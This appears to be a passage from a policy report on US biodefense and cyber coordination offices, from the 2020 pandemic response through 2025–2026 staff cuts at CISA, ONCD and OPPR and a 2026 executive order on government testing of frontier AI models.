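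GAO thought the third step had a more serious problem. Agencies did not know who would make or enforce joint decisions if closing a gap meant moving money from one department to another. Officials at half the agencies were unsure how the team would use their lists to set priorities. HHS had also asked Congress for $5 million to run the process in fiscal 2020 but did not get it, and some agencies could not lend the team a full-time employee. There was also little information about hospitals, state health departments and companies, which have much of the country's capacity to detect and treat disease.

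GAO published the audit on February 19, 2020, three weeks after the White House had formed its coronavirus task force, and repeated the finding to Congress in March. HSToday reported that Lieberman also thought implementation had been slow, although he called the strategy "a good document". HHS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. In August 2020 the coordination team adopted written rules for setting priorities, with a weighted vote among its members, and GAO counted that recommendation as carried out. Such a vote can give every agency a chance to influence the list of priorities, but it cannot make a department that loses give up any money. GAO later closed the other three recommendations as no longer valid, because Biden disbanded the team when he moved the work to the White House in 2022.

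### Who led the COVID-19 response, January to April 2020

Under the 2006 law, HHS led the federal medical response to an emergency. In 2019, the department rehearsed for a pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which involved a new influenza virus from China. The draft report on the exercise described confusion among federal agencies about who was in charge. The health secretary also led the steering committee for the national biodefense strategy. When the COVID-19 pandemic came, the White House used none of these arrangements for long.

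| Date in 2020 | Change of lead |
|---|---|
| January 29 | The White House announces a task force under Alex Azar, the health secretary, with the NSC coordinating |
| February 26 | Trump puts Vice President Mike Pence in charge, while Azar keeps the title of chairman |
| February 27 | Pence names Deborah Birx, who ran the State Department's global AIDS program, as response coordinator |
| March 19 | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, takes over operations from HHS |
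| April 16 | The White House publishes guidelines for reopening and leaves the decisions to state governors |

Other people also had parts of the job. An assistant secretary at HHS coordinated testing from mid-March, and Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser, ran a separate team, including business volunteers, that looked for medical supplies.

The transfer to FEMA caused the most visible problems. On March 13 the government had adopted a response plan that kept HHS in the lead, and less than a week later the transfer made that part of the plan out of date. FEMA knows how to move goods and money quickly, but it had planned mainly for disasters such as hurricanes, when it can bring in supplies from unaffected parts of the country. This time every state wanted the same masks and ventilators at once, most of the masks came from abroad, and FEMA had to learn the medical supply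 business while running the operation. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense later described states and cities bidding against one another for protective equipment and test materials, and called the result chaos.

A shortage on that scale would have happened whoever led the response, because the national stockpile held too few masks. But a lead agency that had practiced for the role could have told the states much earlier how it would divide the available masks. Nobody has convincingly estimated how many days or lives were lost because of the changes.

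The worst failure of February 2020 was testing, and fragmentation between departments cannot explain it. The CDC sent state laboratories a faulty test, and Food and Drug Administration rules kept many other laboratories from using their own until February 29. Both agencies belong to HHS, so Secretary Alex Azar, who was leading the coronavirus task force at the time, had legal authority over both during the several weeks the country lost.

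Pence's appointment was also an unplanned trial of the panel's 2015 idea. He had the access that the panel valued, and could call governors and cabinet secretaries and expect an answer. But he could not stop Trump from publicly contradicting the task force's health advice, and as a candidate for reelection he had reasons not to contradict Trump himself. The panel's members could fairly reply that they had wanted the vice president to have a strategy, a council and control over budgets before a crisis, and that Pence had none of these when he took over during one. Still, his experience counts against the hope that the office would have enough authority whoever held it, because a vice president's influence is limited by the president's willingness to listen.

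The most successful part of the response had a different structure. Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, put a scientist from the drug industry and an Army general in charge of vaccine development, with staff from HHS and the Defense Department and billions of dollars that the program could commit before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Vaccines were in use by December. The program had one product to deliver, a great deal of money and leaders with no other job, conditions that a coordinator for all of biodefense is unlikely to have. Decades of earlier research also contributed to its success.

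### The commission's count in 2021

In March 2021 the commission reviewed progress on the 87 action items. It had said in 2015 that the government could carry out all of them within five years. By its count, from 2015 to 2020 the government completed 3, took some action on 56 and did nothing about 22. It addressed the other 6 only through emergency measures during the pandemic.

The commission was judging the response to its own advice, and "some action" can cover anything from a first meeting to a nearly finished program. Even so, only three recommendations were complete. The most visible success was the 2018 strategy, but the commission thought little had come of it before the pandemic. The first full assessment of biodefense programs and spending reached the White House in late 2020, too late to influence that year's decisions.

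The commission's chairmen wrote that adopting its recommendations would have greatly helped to prevent COVID-19 from becoming a pandemic. This is hard to believe, because the virus had spread through many countries by the time most governments reacted, and many of the recommendations dealt with American hospitals, laboratories and budgets. Elsewhere in the report, the commission admitted that fully using the 2018 strategy would have exposed some of the problems earlier, but that nobody would ever know what other difference it would have made.

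The commission had better evidence for its findings on leadership. The steering committee could not compel other departments to attend its meetings, provide information or change their spending, because one department cannot give orders to another. The commission concluded that only the White House could. It still considered the vice president the ideal leader but accepted that two presidents had not been interested, and it called the NSC perhaps the second-best choice. It proposed a deputy national security adviser for biodefense, overseen by the vice president, with one team for domestic health threats and another for global ones.

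Biden had already brought back the NSC directorate and appointed his own COVID-19 coordinator. In October 2022 he issued a new biodefense strategy with more detail on each agency's role, and the White House replaced HHS as the lead. Congress wanted an office that the next president could not simply close.

### A pandemic office created by law

The pandemic had killed more than a million Americans by the time Biden signed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, as part of a large spending law, on December 29, 2022. It created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in the Executive Office of the President. The terms are in the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* section. The director is the president's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness and response, sits on the NSC and the Domestic Policy Council, and has to:

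- give departments "strategic direction" on goals and help them measure progress
- provide leadership on the National Biodefense Strategy, in consultation with the health secretary
- oversee how agencies coordinate their work on vaccines, drugs and medical supplies
- oversee exercises, and see that agencies act on the lessons as far as feasible
- lead a standing working group of departments
- report to Congress every two years on threats, federal roles and obstacles

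The duty to follow up on exercises addressed a weakness in how agencies used them. GAO has found that agencies hold joint exercises but do not routinely analyze the results together to identify problems. The Crimson Contagion exercise had identified a weakness that nobody fixed in time.

The pandemic office's director has weaker powers than the National Cyber Director, although the duties sound stronger. Departments are "authorized" but not required to give the director information. The director has no right to review agencies' budget requests and can only consult OMB. The president appoints the director without the Senate's approval. That makes it easier to fill the post quickly, and a president may trust such an adviser more, but it gives up the standing that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission wanted the cyber director to have.

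Congress limited the pandemic office to 25 employees, while the cyber director may hire up to 75 under special rules. The pandemic office's director can borrow people from another department only if the head of that department agrees. In an outbreak, the CDC and the Agriculture Department would be least willing to lend the experts the office needs most.

The section also doesn't authorize any money. OPPR cost about $2 million to run in 2024, and Biden asked Congress for $6.2 million for 2025, mainly to add staff, according to TIME. Of its 18 staff members in January 2025, 14 were career employees on temporary assignment, who could return to their regular jobs when their assignments ended. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024, while a former leader of the office claims it had more than 20 experts, in an article for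 Think Global Health, an online magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Two White House teams for one subject

Biden appointed Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force major general and physician, as OPPR's first director from August 7, 2023, more than seven months after Congress created the office. Friedrichs had been the NSC's senior director for global health security and biodefense. According to the White House, OPPR took over its COVID-19 and mpox teams.

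The pandemic office did not take over Friedrichs's old directorate, which stayed on the NSC staff. The two teams shared a subject that is hard to divide, because an outbreak abroad may become a domestic one within days, and nobody may know at first whether it is natural. The law required the director to avoid unnecessary duplication, but it did not specify which team should defer to the other. In 2024 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote that the split had made implementation harder than Congress had realized. Friedrichs knew the NSC's work well, which probably reduced the friction, but his successors might not have the same advantage. The National Cyber Director had much the same problem with Anne Neuberger's post at the NSC.

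In March 2024, Friedrichs told a House subcommittee that the office, then seven months old, was collecting lessons from COVID-19, updating federal plans and developing ways to advise on budgets (Friedrichs, 2024, *Prepared Statement of Dr. (Maj Gen, Ret.) Paul Friedrichs*). The law required a review of federal plans and past reports by the end of 2023, but he was still assembling the findings.

Friedrichs's most concrete example of results concerned respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which puts many infants in the hospital. A new immunization for babies was in short supply in the winter of 2023, and after several meetings with the administration, the manufacturers released hundreds of thousands of extra doses early. This is a good use of a White House office, which can get a company's attention without legal power. He also reported that COVID-19 deaths that season were 46 percent lower than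 a year earlier, but immunity in the population had been growing, and he offered no evidence that the office had caused the decline.

### Bird flu

The first real test began that same month, when officials discovered H5N1 bird flu in American dairy cattle. The virus passed from cows and poultry to people who worked with them. By January 2025 the United States had recorded at least 66 human infections, most among dairy workers, and one death, of a 65-year-old in Louisiana who had been exposed to backyard birds. There was no sign of person-to-person spread.

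Bird flu in cattle needs a coordinator more than most diseases because the Agriculture Department is responsible for the cows, the CDC for the workers and the Food and Drug Administration for the safety of milk, while states regulate most of what happens on a farm. OPPR set up a team from these and other agencies. TIME credits the federal effort with monitoring large farms, paying farmers for losses and sending protective gear to affected states. OPPR also worked with states to test more batches of milk, which can reveal infected herds without a visit to each farm. It oversaw payments to drug companies for millions more doses of H5N1 vaccine and worked with Moderna on another vaccine in case the virus changed.

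Most of this praise comes from people who worked in the office or supported it, and the outbreak kept spreading. The Agriculture Department waited until December 2024, about nine months after the discovery, to order a national program of milk testing. Farmers feared losing income, and some states did not want federal inspectors on their farms, so even a stronger office might have had to move slowly. But OPPR could not order the tests itself. By most accounts it brought the agencies together and kept them talking, though the agencies still made the decisions.

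The former leader who wrote in Think Global Health is proudest of some less visible work, including a survey of all federal investments in vaccines, drugs and tests. The survey showed what the country had and lacked and, by this account, led to some research money being moved toward threats such as bird flu. GAO had been asking for such an overview for years. The former leader is not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible, because a survey needs cooperation and persistence more than authority. Friedrichs also invited outside experts to help, including the Stanford researcher David Relman, whose topics ranged from bird flu to the security of genetic data, according to CISAC's *David Relman appointed to serve for the Office of Pandemic Preparedness*. This was a lot of work for fewer than 25 people, and all of them had left by the middle of 2025.

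### The 2024 Blueprint

The commission published a new edition of its Blueprint on April 17, 2024, three weeks after Lieberman's death, and dedicated it to him. The Blueprint had grown to 36 recommendations and 185 action items. The imaginary attack at the beginning was also larger, killing at least 280,000 Americans. The commission counted 15 departments, 9 independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution as having some responsibility for biodefense.

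The government made some progress in tracking biodefense spending. Since 2020 Congress had required OMB to report on it each year, and the first report, in January 2023, put the total at about $12 billion for fiscal 2022. That was twice the outside estimates from before the pandemic, though the totals depend heavily on what counts as biodefense. OMB did not break the figure down by department or match it to the tasks in the strategy, so nobody could yet use it to find gaps. The commission wanted one official at OMB to manage the whole biodefense budget, and it asked Congress for dedicated money for OPPR and the other White House offices that work on biodefense.

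The main change was that the commission now wanted the national security adviser, not the vice president, to lead national biodefense. It asked Congress to amend the National Security Act of 1947 to give the adviser this role and to create a deputy adviser to do the daily work. The NSC directorate would become permanent by law. OPPR would keep its advisory role, take on recovery after a pandemic, and work with the other White House offices under the national security adviser's leadership.

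This plan would settle the overlap between the two teams by putting one person above both. It also follows practice, since presidents had repeatedly turned to the NSC staff for this work. But a national security adviser has even less time than a vice president and will put wars ahead of preparing for an outbreak that may not happen for years, so the plan would depend on the deputy. A national security adviser closed the directorate in 2018, which is presumably why the commission wanted a law to protect it.

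A law may not be enough. The commission noted in 2015 that Congress had also created the coordinator for weapons of mass destruction by law, and that Bush left that post empty. A president who did not want a deputy adviser for biodefense could do the same.

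## 2025 and 2026: staff cuts and turnover test the cyber and biodefense offices

Congress established CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the pandemic office (OPPR) in law partly so that they would outlast a change of president. Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 tested all three. CISA had already been through one transition, in 2021, and its budget grew afterwards. This was the first for the other two, which had opened under Joe Biden.

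Trump did not abolish any of the three offices, but he and his appointees cut staff, left posts vacant and moved work elsewhere. None of this needed a vote in Congress. By December 1, 2026, the offices had fared very differently.

| | CISA | ONCD | OPPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in January 2025 | About 3,400 | Unclear | 18, of whom six stayed on under Trump |
| Lowest reported level | About 2,200 | Smaller than before, by press accounts | None, for about a year |
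| Head since January 2025 | Acting directors only | Confirmed director from August 2025 to November 2026 | None until July 2026 |
| Position on December 1, 2026 | Rehiring, with a disputed nominee | Acting director, with a nominee before the Senate | A director on loan from HHS |

### Why the administration shrank CISA

The dispute behind the CISA cuts began with the 2020 election. In 2018, Trump had called the law that created the agency "vital". Two years later, CISA ran a website, Rumor Control, to correct false claims about the vote, and the agency found no evidence of tampering. Trump claimed otherwise and pushed out its director, Christopher Krebs (Michigan Public, 2025). In his second term, Trump's officials argued that CISA's work on misinformation had amounted to censorship. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, wanted the agency "back on mission" and no longer a "Ministry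 of Truth", according to The Cipher Brief's *Cyber experts urge U.S. officials to speed up reorganization efforts*.

Most of those who left accepted offers to resign or retire early. DHS made the first offers in February 2025, and about 600 people accepted a second round. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, left in the first months, including virtually all the senior officials. By the end of the year, more than a third of the workforce had left, and DHS had reportedly moved some of the remaining staff to immigration enforcement.

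This was a poor way to achieve what Noem said she wanted. She could have closed the teams that dealt with misinformation and left the rest alone. An offer open to most of the staff attracts people who are near retirement or can easily find other work, whatever their job. Experienced security specialists are especially likely to accept, because companies pay them well.

The White House also asked Congress for a permanent reduction, proposing in its fiscal 2026 budget to cut 1,083 CISA positions, from 3,732 to 2,649, and nearly 17 percent of the agency's funding. (The 3,732 is higher than the actual staff of about 3,400, probably because some positions were vacant.) The House Appropriations Committee approved $2.7 billion, a cut of only 5 percent, according to *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma 2025). But the committee's funding could not keep staff from leaving, and by June 2026 CISA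 had about 2,200 people, some 450 fewer than the White House had proposed to keep.

### Work that stopped

CISA ended its funding for outside election security programs and largely stopped helping state and local election officials. These decisions followed from the administration's complaint about misinformation, although protecting voting systems from intruders is different from correcting rumors.

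Other changes had less to do with that complaint. On Trump's first day back in office, DHS closed the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had studied major incidents since 2022 and recommended improvements. DHS also abolished an advisory council that for nearly two decades had given companies legal protection to share information with the government. Ma reports that operators of critical infrastructure then became less willing to talk to officials because they feared sensitive data could become public. Losing the council may have hurt CISA as much as some of the staff departures.

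In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. Barack Obama's 2016 directive on cyber incidents remained in force and still assigned the center the lead role in intelligence support. The closure also ended monthly classified briefings for companies that run critical infrastructure.

Nobody has measured how much less secure American networks became because of the cuts. Former employees say that CISA is doing less, which is surely true after it lost a third of its staff, but their accounts do not show which attacks a larger agency would have caught. In August 2026, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to study the cuts and complained that Congress did not know enough about them (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*).

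### Rehiring under acting directors

The first public sign of a reversal came on November 5, 2025, when CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, wrote in a memo that recent staff losses had limited the agency and announced plans to recruit, according to IT Brew's *CISA to prioritize new hires in 2026* (2025). He gave priority to state cybersecurity coordinators and regional advisers, who help local governments and companies protect themselves. Those jobs are close to the core mission Noem had described, so the departures had evidently reached well beyond the work she objected to.

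In June 2026 Nick Andersen, a later acting director, announced a drive to hire 329 people. That month Markwayne Mullin, who had succeeded Noem in March, told a congressional panel that CISA had around 2,200 people, probably needed about 2,800 and could hire up to 3,400, according to The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*. He said the agency needed more people because cyberattacks were "only getting stronger", and he expected the rebuilding to take a year or more after the Senate confirmed a director.

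Meanwhile, the White House budget for fiscal 2027 proposed eliminating nearly 900 jobs, MeriTalk noted. The two plans may conflict less than they seem to if the budget would mainly cut vacant positions. Even so, a specialist choosing between CISA and a private employer would have had reason to wonder how long a CISA job would last. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, warned that it would be hard to win people back after officials had publicly criticized the agency and pushed staff out.

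Security clearances slowed the work further. About 250 prospective employees were waiting for them in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In November 2026, after a wave of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, the White House waived the limits on CISA's hiring. In an announcement that didn't mention the earlier cuts, it said the agency had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected more than 400 others in the coming months. If nobody else left, that would bring the staff to about 2,800, Mullin's figure, still about 600 fewer than in late 2024.

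CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. One nominee withdrew in April 2026. The next nominee was Michael LoSapio, the top security executive at Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts. At his hearing on November 19, senators questioned him about the proposed cuts to staff and funding. *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026) reports that LoSapio faces opposition from both parties and that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said he lacked the independence the job requires.

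The lack of a confirmed director may help explain why CISA had only a minor part in policy on AI-enabled hacking. In May 2026 someone in the industry described the agency as "at the table, not in the game" (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). A draft executive order at the time would have given CISA a coordinating role on software flaws. But in October, Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) found no sign of CISA in the administration's latest AI security project.

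### The rise and removal of the National Cyber Director

Trump nominated Sean Cairncross, a longtime Republican National Committee official, as National Cyber Director. Senators questioned his lack of cybersecurity experience but confirmed him on August 2, 2025. By then, ONCD had gone more than six months without a confirmed head, about as long as it had waited for its first one in 2021.

Sabin cites press reports that ONCD shrank under Trump but gives no headcount or budget, so its loss is hard to compare with CISA's. The office continued to depend on borrowed staff. In June 2026 Steve Casapulla, who ran CISA's infrastructure security division, joined it on detail as assistant director for policy. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) reports that his move set off a series of leadership changes at CISA, the agency ONCD was supposed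 to help, as CISA was preparing to hire hundreds of people.

Cairncross nonetheless became one of the most visible officials on AI. In the spring of 2026 he helped lead the response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had proved able to carry out cyberattacks. He also carried out a June executive order meant to give the government more information about new models before their release. Neither task was among the duties Congress gave his post in 2021, and his office was smaller than before. His influence depended mainly on the president's confidence in him, as Costello and Montgomery had expected of any director.

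Cairncross lost the job within days of the November outages, which were caused by repairs to flaws that AI had found. Administration officials announced his departure on November 19. Trump told reporters that he "didn't think that person was good enough", according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). A person familiar with the change said that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job and that replacing him had been one of the first tasks of Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. But Cairncross had the same credentials when Trump nominated him, so the outages and the new chief of staff better explain the timing.

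The White House changed its plan for replacing him within four days. It first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. She had run cybersecurity at the consumer goods company Unilever and at Estée Lauder, so the complaint about his background did not apply to her. Trump then decided to nominate her for the permanent job after what a White House official called "overwhelming" support from industry and government (Matishak, 2026, *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*). The official explained that a nominee cannot also serve as acting director, so Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took the acting post in addition to his others, and Davies became a senior adviser in the office. Trump sent her nomination to the Senate on November 30 (Asianet Newsable, *President Trump Sends 10 New Nominations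 to Senate Amid Cyber Shakeup*).

On November 25 the White House said it would reorganize its cyber policy and operations teams under the NSC and the Homeland Security Council, a parallel body for domestic threats. Prokerala's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* (2026) reports that ONCD will become part of the new structure, but the White House gave no completion date. Combining the teams could end the old rivalry between the director and the NSC's cyber staff. It would also move ONCD toward the NSC-based arrangement that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission rejected in 2020, although Biden had already moved partway in that direction.

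### An empty pandemic office

OPPR was the most exposed of the three offices because most of its staff were on loan. Its former leader wrote in Think Global Health that the Trump administration inherited six people, all of whom had left by the end of June 2025.

Accounts differ on whether Trump ever appointed anyone to run OPPR. NOTUS reports that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, led it until he resigned. OPPR's former leader says that several outlets made this mistake in February 2025, and that Parker was the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. The second account is probably right, since its author knew the office and gives Parker's exact title. If so, OPPR had no director from Biden's last day until July 2026. Parker and a few NSC colleagues did the White House's pandemic work until they left one by one. Parker resigned in July 2025, after which his directorate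 was also empty.

Over the following year, a changing group of people covered biological security part-time. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*, The Washington Post found that they included a junior fellow without a security clearance, an Air Force doctor who advised the White House medical office, and two CIA employees with little expertise. As many as 30 people had worked on biological security in Biden's White House. That number includes NSC staff, so it is larger than any estimate for OPPR alone.

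The staff cuts and turnover had at least one visible consequence, a delay in new guidelines for "gain-of-function" research, which can make germs more dangerous. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order that paused this research and gave the White House science office deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days to produce the guidelines. More than a year later, the office had not released them. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible for the subject "keep turning over". Some delay was likely under any staffing because scientists disagree about which experiments are too risky. But OPPR had done this kind of work under Biden by getting agencies to finish biosecurity policies.

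The White House began refilling the posts in July 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo that was on course to become the largest ever recorded. Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, came on detail from HHS to lead OPPR. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC as director for bioresponse. Former officials praised both but thought two people could not do the work. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as director on November 10, and listed the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant.

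Sources disagree on whether OPPR had one or two staff members. NOTUS counts only Brenner, while SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), a digest for environmental journalists, gives two. The second person may be Idowu, who works on the same subject but for the NSC. By either count, the office was far below the 25 employees that Congress allowed.

The White House says that pandemic work continued, shared among the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council. There is a serious argument for the move. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, published in September 2026, points out that a separate OPPR had itself divided pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefense, which was already at the NSC. It adds that a new president's reorganization is not in itself evidence that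 the country is less prepared. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which the Atlantic Council now houses, had complained about the same split in 2024, under Biden, so the argument is not just an excuse for Trump's decision.

The argument would be stronger if the people had moved along with the work. OPPR's staff handed over the outbreak playbook they had written, but by late July 2025 the NSC directorate that should have used it was empty. The Atlantic Council article acknowledges that the cuts left too few officials, and it recommends adding NSC staff and having the national security adviser lead biodefense. That adviser, Marco Rubio, is also secretary of state, so he would have very little time for the job and a deputy would have to do most of it.

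### The Solarium project's yearly counts

Congress asked the Solarium Commission to review each year how far the government had carried out the commission's cyber recommendations, and a successor project, CSC 2.0, continues the reviews. Ma wrote the fifth, published in October 2025. It sorts the 82 recommendations from March 2020 into five categories. The table combines two of them.

| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | On track | Limited progress or significant barriers |
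|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.0% | 13.4% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| 2022 | 30.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 14.6% |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 28.0% | 22.0% | 9.7% |
| 2024 | 47.6% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 34.1% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

The number of implemented recommendations fell from 39 to 29, the first substantial reversal after four years of gains. Ma blames cuts at CISA and in science programs, a State Department reorganization that split up its cyber diplomats, and the lack of stable leadership at several agencies. The count predates the 2026 rehiring.

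The categories measure official action more than results. A recommendation counts as implemented if Congress has passed it into law, the president has issued an executive order, or someone has taken "other definitive action". One that is "on track" may only be under consideration. The 48 percent figure for 2024 therefore means that officials had formally done about half of what the commission asked, and does not measure how secure the country's networks were.

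By that definition, a recommendation that Congress enacted should count as implemented until Congress repeals it, and Congress repealed hardly any of these. Some of the fall reflects real reversals, such as the closure of the intelligence center. But some of it is probably because the project had begun to check whether enacted reforms still had the people and money to work. That is a better test, but it makes the 2025 figure less comparable with the earlier ones.

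CSC 2.0 is also evaluating progress on recommendations that it exists partly to promote. It had reason to advertise progress in the early years and has reason to sound an alarm now, when it wants the White House to restore CISA's staff and give ONCD more authority. Its summaries can overstate progress. According to the text of the 2025 report, more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including those from later papers, are implemented or nearly so, but the report's chart shows at most 79, or 68 percent. The direction of the change is easier to trust than the exact percentages because it is consistent with CISA's staff numbers, which came from officials.

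### Legal existence and working capacity

OPPR and the NSC's biosecurity directorate worked on the same subject in the same White House, but only OPPR had a basis in law. Both were empty by the end of July 2025, and each got one new official about a year later. The law evidently did not keep OPPR staffed, but it did preserve the office's name, its duties and a post that the president could fill quickly. It also let critics say that the administration was failing to meet a legal obligation, a stronger complaint than they could make about the directorate.

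CISA kept functioning mainly because it was large and employed most of its staff directly. After losing a third of them, it could still issue Binding Operational Directives, including one in June 2026. An office of 18 that loses a dozen people has no such spare capacity. The law capped OPPR's staff but set no minimum, and it authorized no money, so it did nothing to protect the jobs there.

Senate confirmation gave Congress a little more influence over the two cyber posts than over OPPR's director, who needs no confirmation. Senators could use LoSapio's hearing to ask about the cuts and can delay his appointment, but the long vacancy in the OPPR post never led to such a hearing. Confirmation did not secure good leadership at ONCD, however. Senators questioned Cairncross's experience in 2025 but approved him anyway, and the White House gave the same objection as its reason for removing him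 15 months later.

None of the three laws could make the president take an interest. The White House filled the pandemic posts during an Ebola outbreak and lifted CISA's hiring limits after the outages. By then CISA needed months to clear new employees, and Brenner had to start without the people who had built her office. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will then be able to hold hearings on the cuts and attach conditions to CISA's funding.

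## 2023 to 2026: how frontier AI duties were divided

While the cyber and biodefense offices were losing staff, the White House gave some of the same agencies new duties on frontier AI. The division of those duties goes back to October 30, 2023, when Joe Biden signed an executive order that spread AI tasks across dozens of agencies. Its one firm obligation for companies, based on a Cold War law on defense production, was that developers of the most powerful models tell the Commerce Department about their training runs and safety tests. Commerce also opened an AI Safety Institute inside its measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test models by agreement with their developers.

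Donald Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, and the reporting obligation ended with it. A second order, whose text CustomsMobile reprints, required three White House advisers to review everything the agencies had done under the first. The institute remained in place, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still had no statutory basis and could test only what developers chose to submit.

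The administration's view changed in April 2026 because of Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, considered too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. The NSA was soon using it to look for flaws in government software, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans*. Yet the government had earlier put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, the Miami Herald reported, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

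### How the White House drafted, withdrew and signed the order

In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) held two meetings with technology companies and their trade groups about Mythos and similar models. The administration was then considering having the Pentagon test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Other officials wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block them. In May, NIST, part of the Commerce Department, announced an interagency task force to assess the national security risks of new models, and leading developers agreed to submit theirs before release, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Within a few weeks, ONCD, the Pentagon and Commerce had all become candidates for similar roles in overseeing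 new models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the strongest advocate of an executive order, belonged to none of them. He worried that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was moving too slowly on the risks to infrastructure and the financial system, according to Politico reporting that Frazier cites. By late May a draft was ready, and the White House had invited AI executives to the signing.

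Trump withdrew the draft hours before the ceremony. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had lobbied against it overnight, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Sacks argued that developers were already working with the government, including through CAISI's testing agreements, and that the order might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow. His first point was fair, but under that arrangement the government would see only what companies offered. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance that Trump would postpone the signing.

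On June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical text. The main change was that developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other partners, down from 90 in the draft.

The accounts of the contest between Bessent and Cairncross rely on unnamed people, some of whom presumably favored one side. Cairncross's caution may also have reflected a disagreement over policy. Hindustan Times reports that he clashed at times with officials and companies over how to increase oversight without burdensome rules. Whatever Cairncross's reasons, Bessent, a cabinet secretary with a large department, set the pace instead of ONCD. But Bessent could not protect the draft from a former adviser who had influence with Trump. Everyone involved depended on persuading Trump, and the last person to do so prevailed, at least for a week or two.

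### Who does what under the order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, divides the work as follows, with deadlines counted from June 2. "Secretary of War" is the administration's title for the defense secretary.

| Task | Who is responsible | Who else has a say | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue Binding Operational Directives and guidance to protect civilian agencies' systems | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | OMB, the national security adviser, the National Cyber Director | 30 days |
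| Protect systems that handle classified and military information | Committee on National Security Systems | Nobody named | 30 days |
| Protect the Pentagon's information systems | Secretary of War | Nobody named | 30 days |
| Form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs | Secretary of the Treasury | The National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | 30 days |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | OMB | The National Cyber Director, CISA | 30 days |
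| Expand a federal hiring program for cyber specialists | Office of Personnel Management | Nobody named | 60 days |
| Design classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA together | The chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST | 60 days |
| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA, other Pentagon officials | None |
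| Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for hacking | Attorney general | Nobody named | None |

For a developer, the process would work like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA director decides, using the classified tests.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", the outside organizations that get it early.
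4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

A developer can decline to take part at any stage. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The National Cyber Director has a say in five of the nine tasks and leads none of them. When the agencies design the framework, they must consult the White House chief of staff "through" him, so he does not speak for his own office. Cairncross nonetheless ended up carrying out the order, until he lost the job in November.

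The order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent, NIST, only a consulting role, although CAISI had the testing agreements and the experience of working with developers. The NSA has more people who understand hacking, and it can compare a model with secret tools that CAISI may never see. But outsiders cannot check where the NSA sets the threshold or whether it treats companies alike. Congress had kept the NSA away from civilian networks for years, and the order now gives the NSA's director a formal role in judging commercial products, though the director can only label them.

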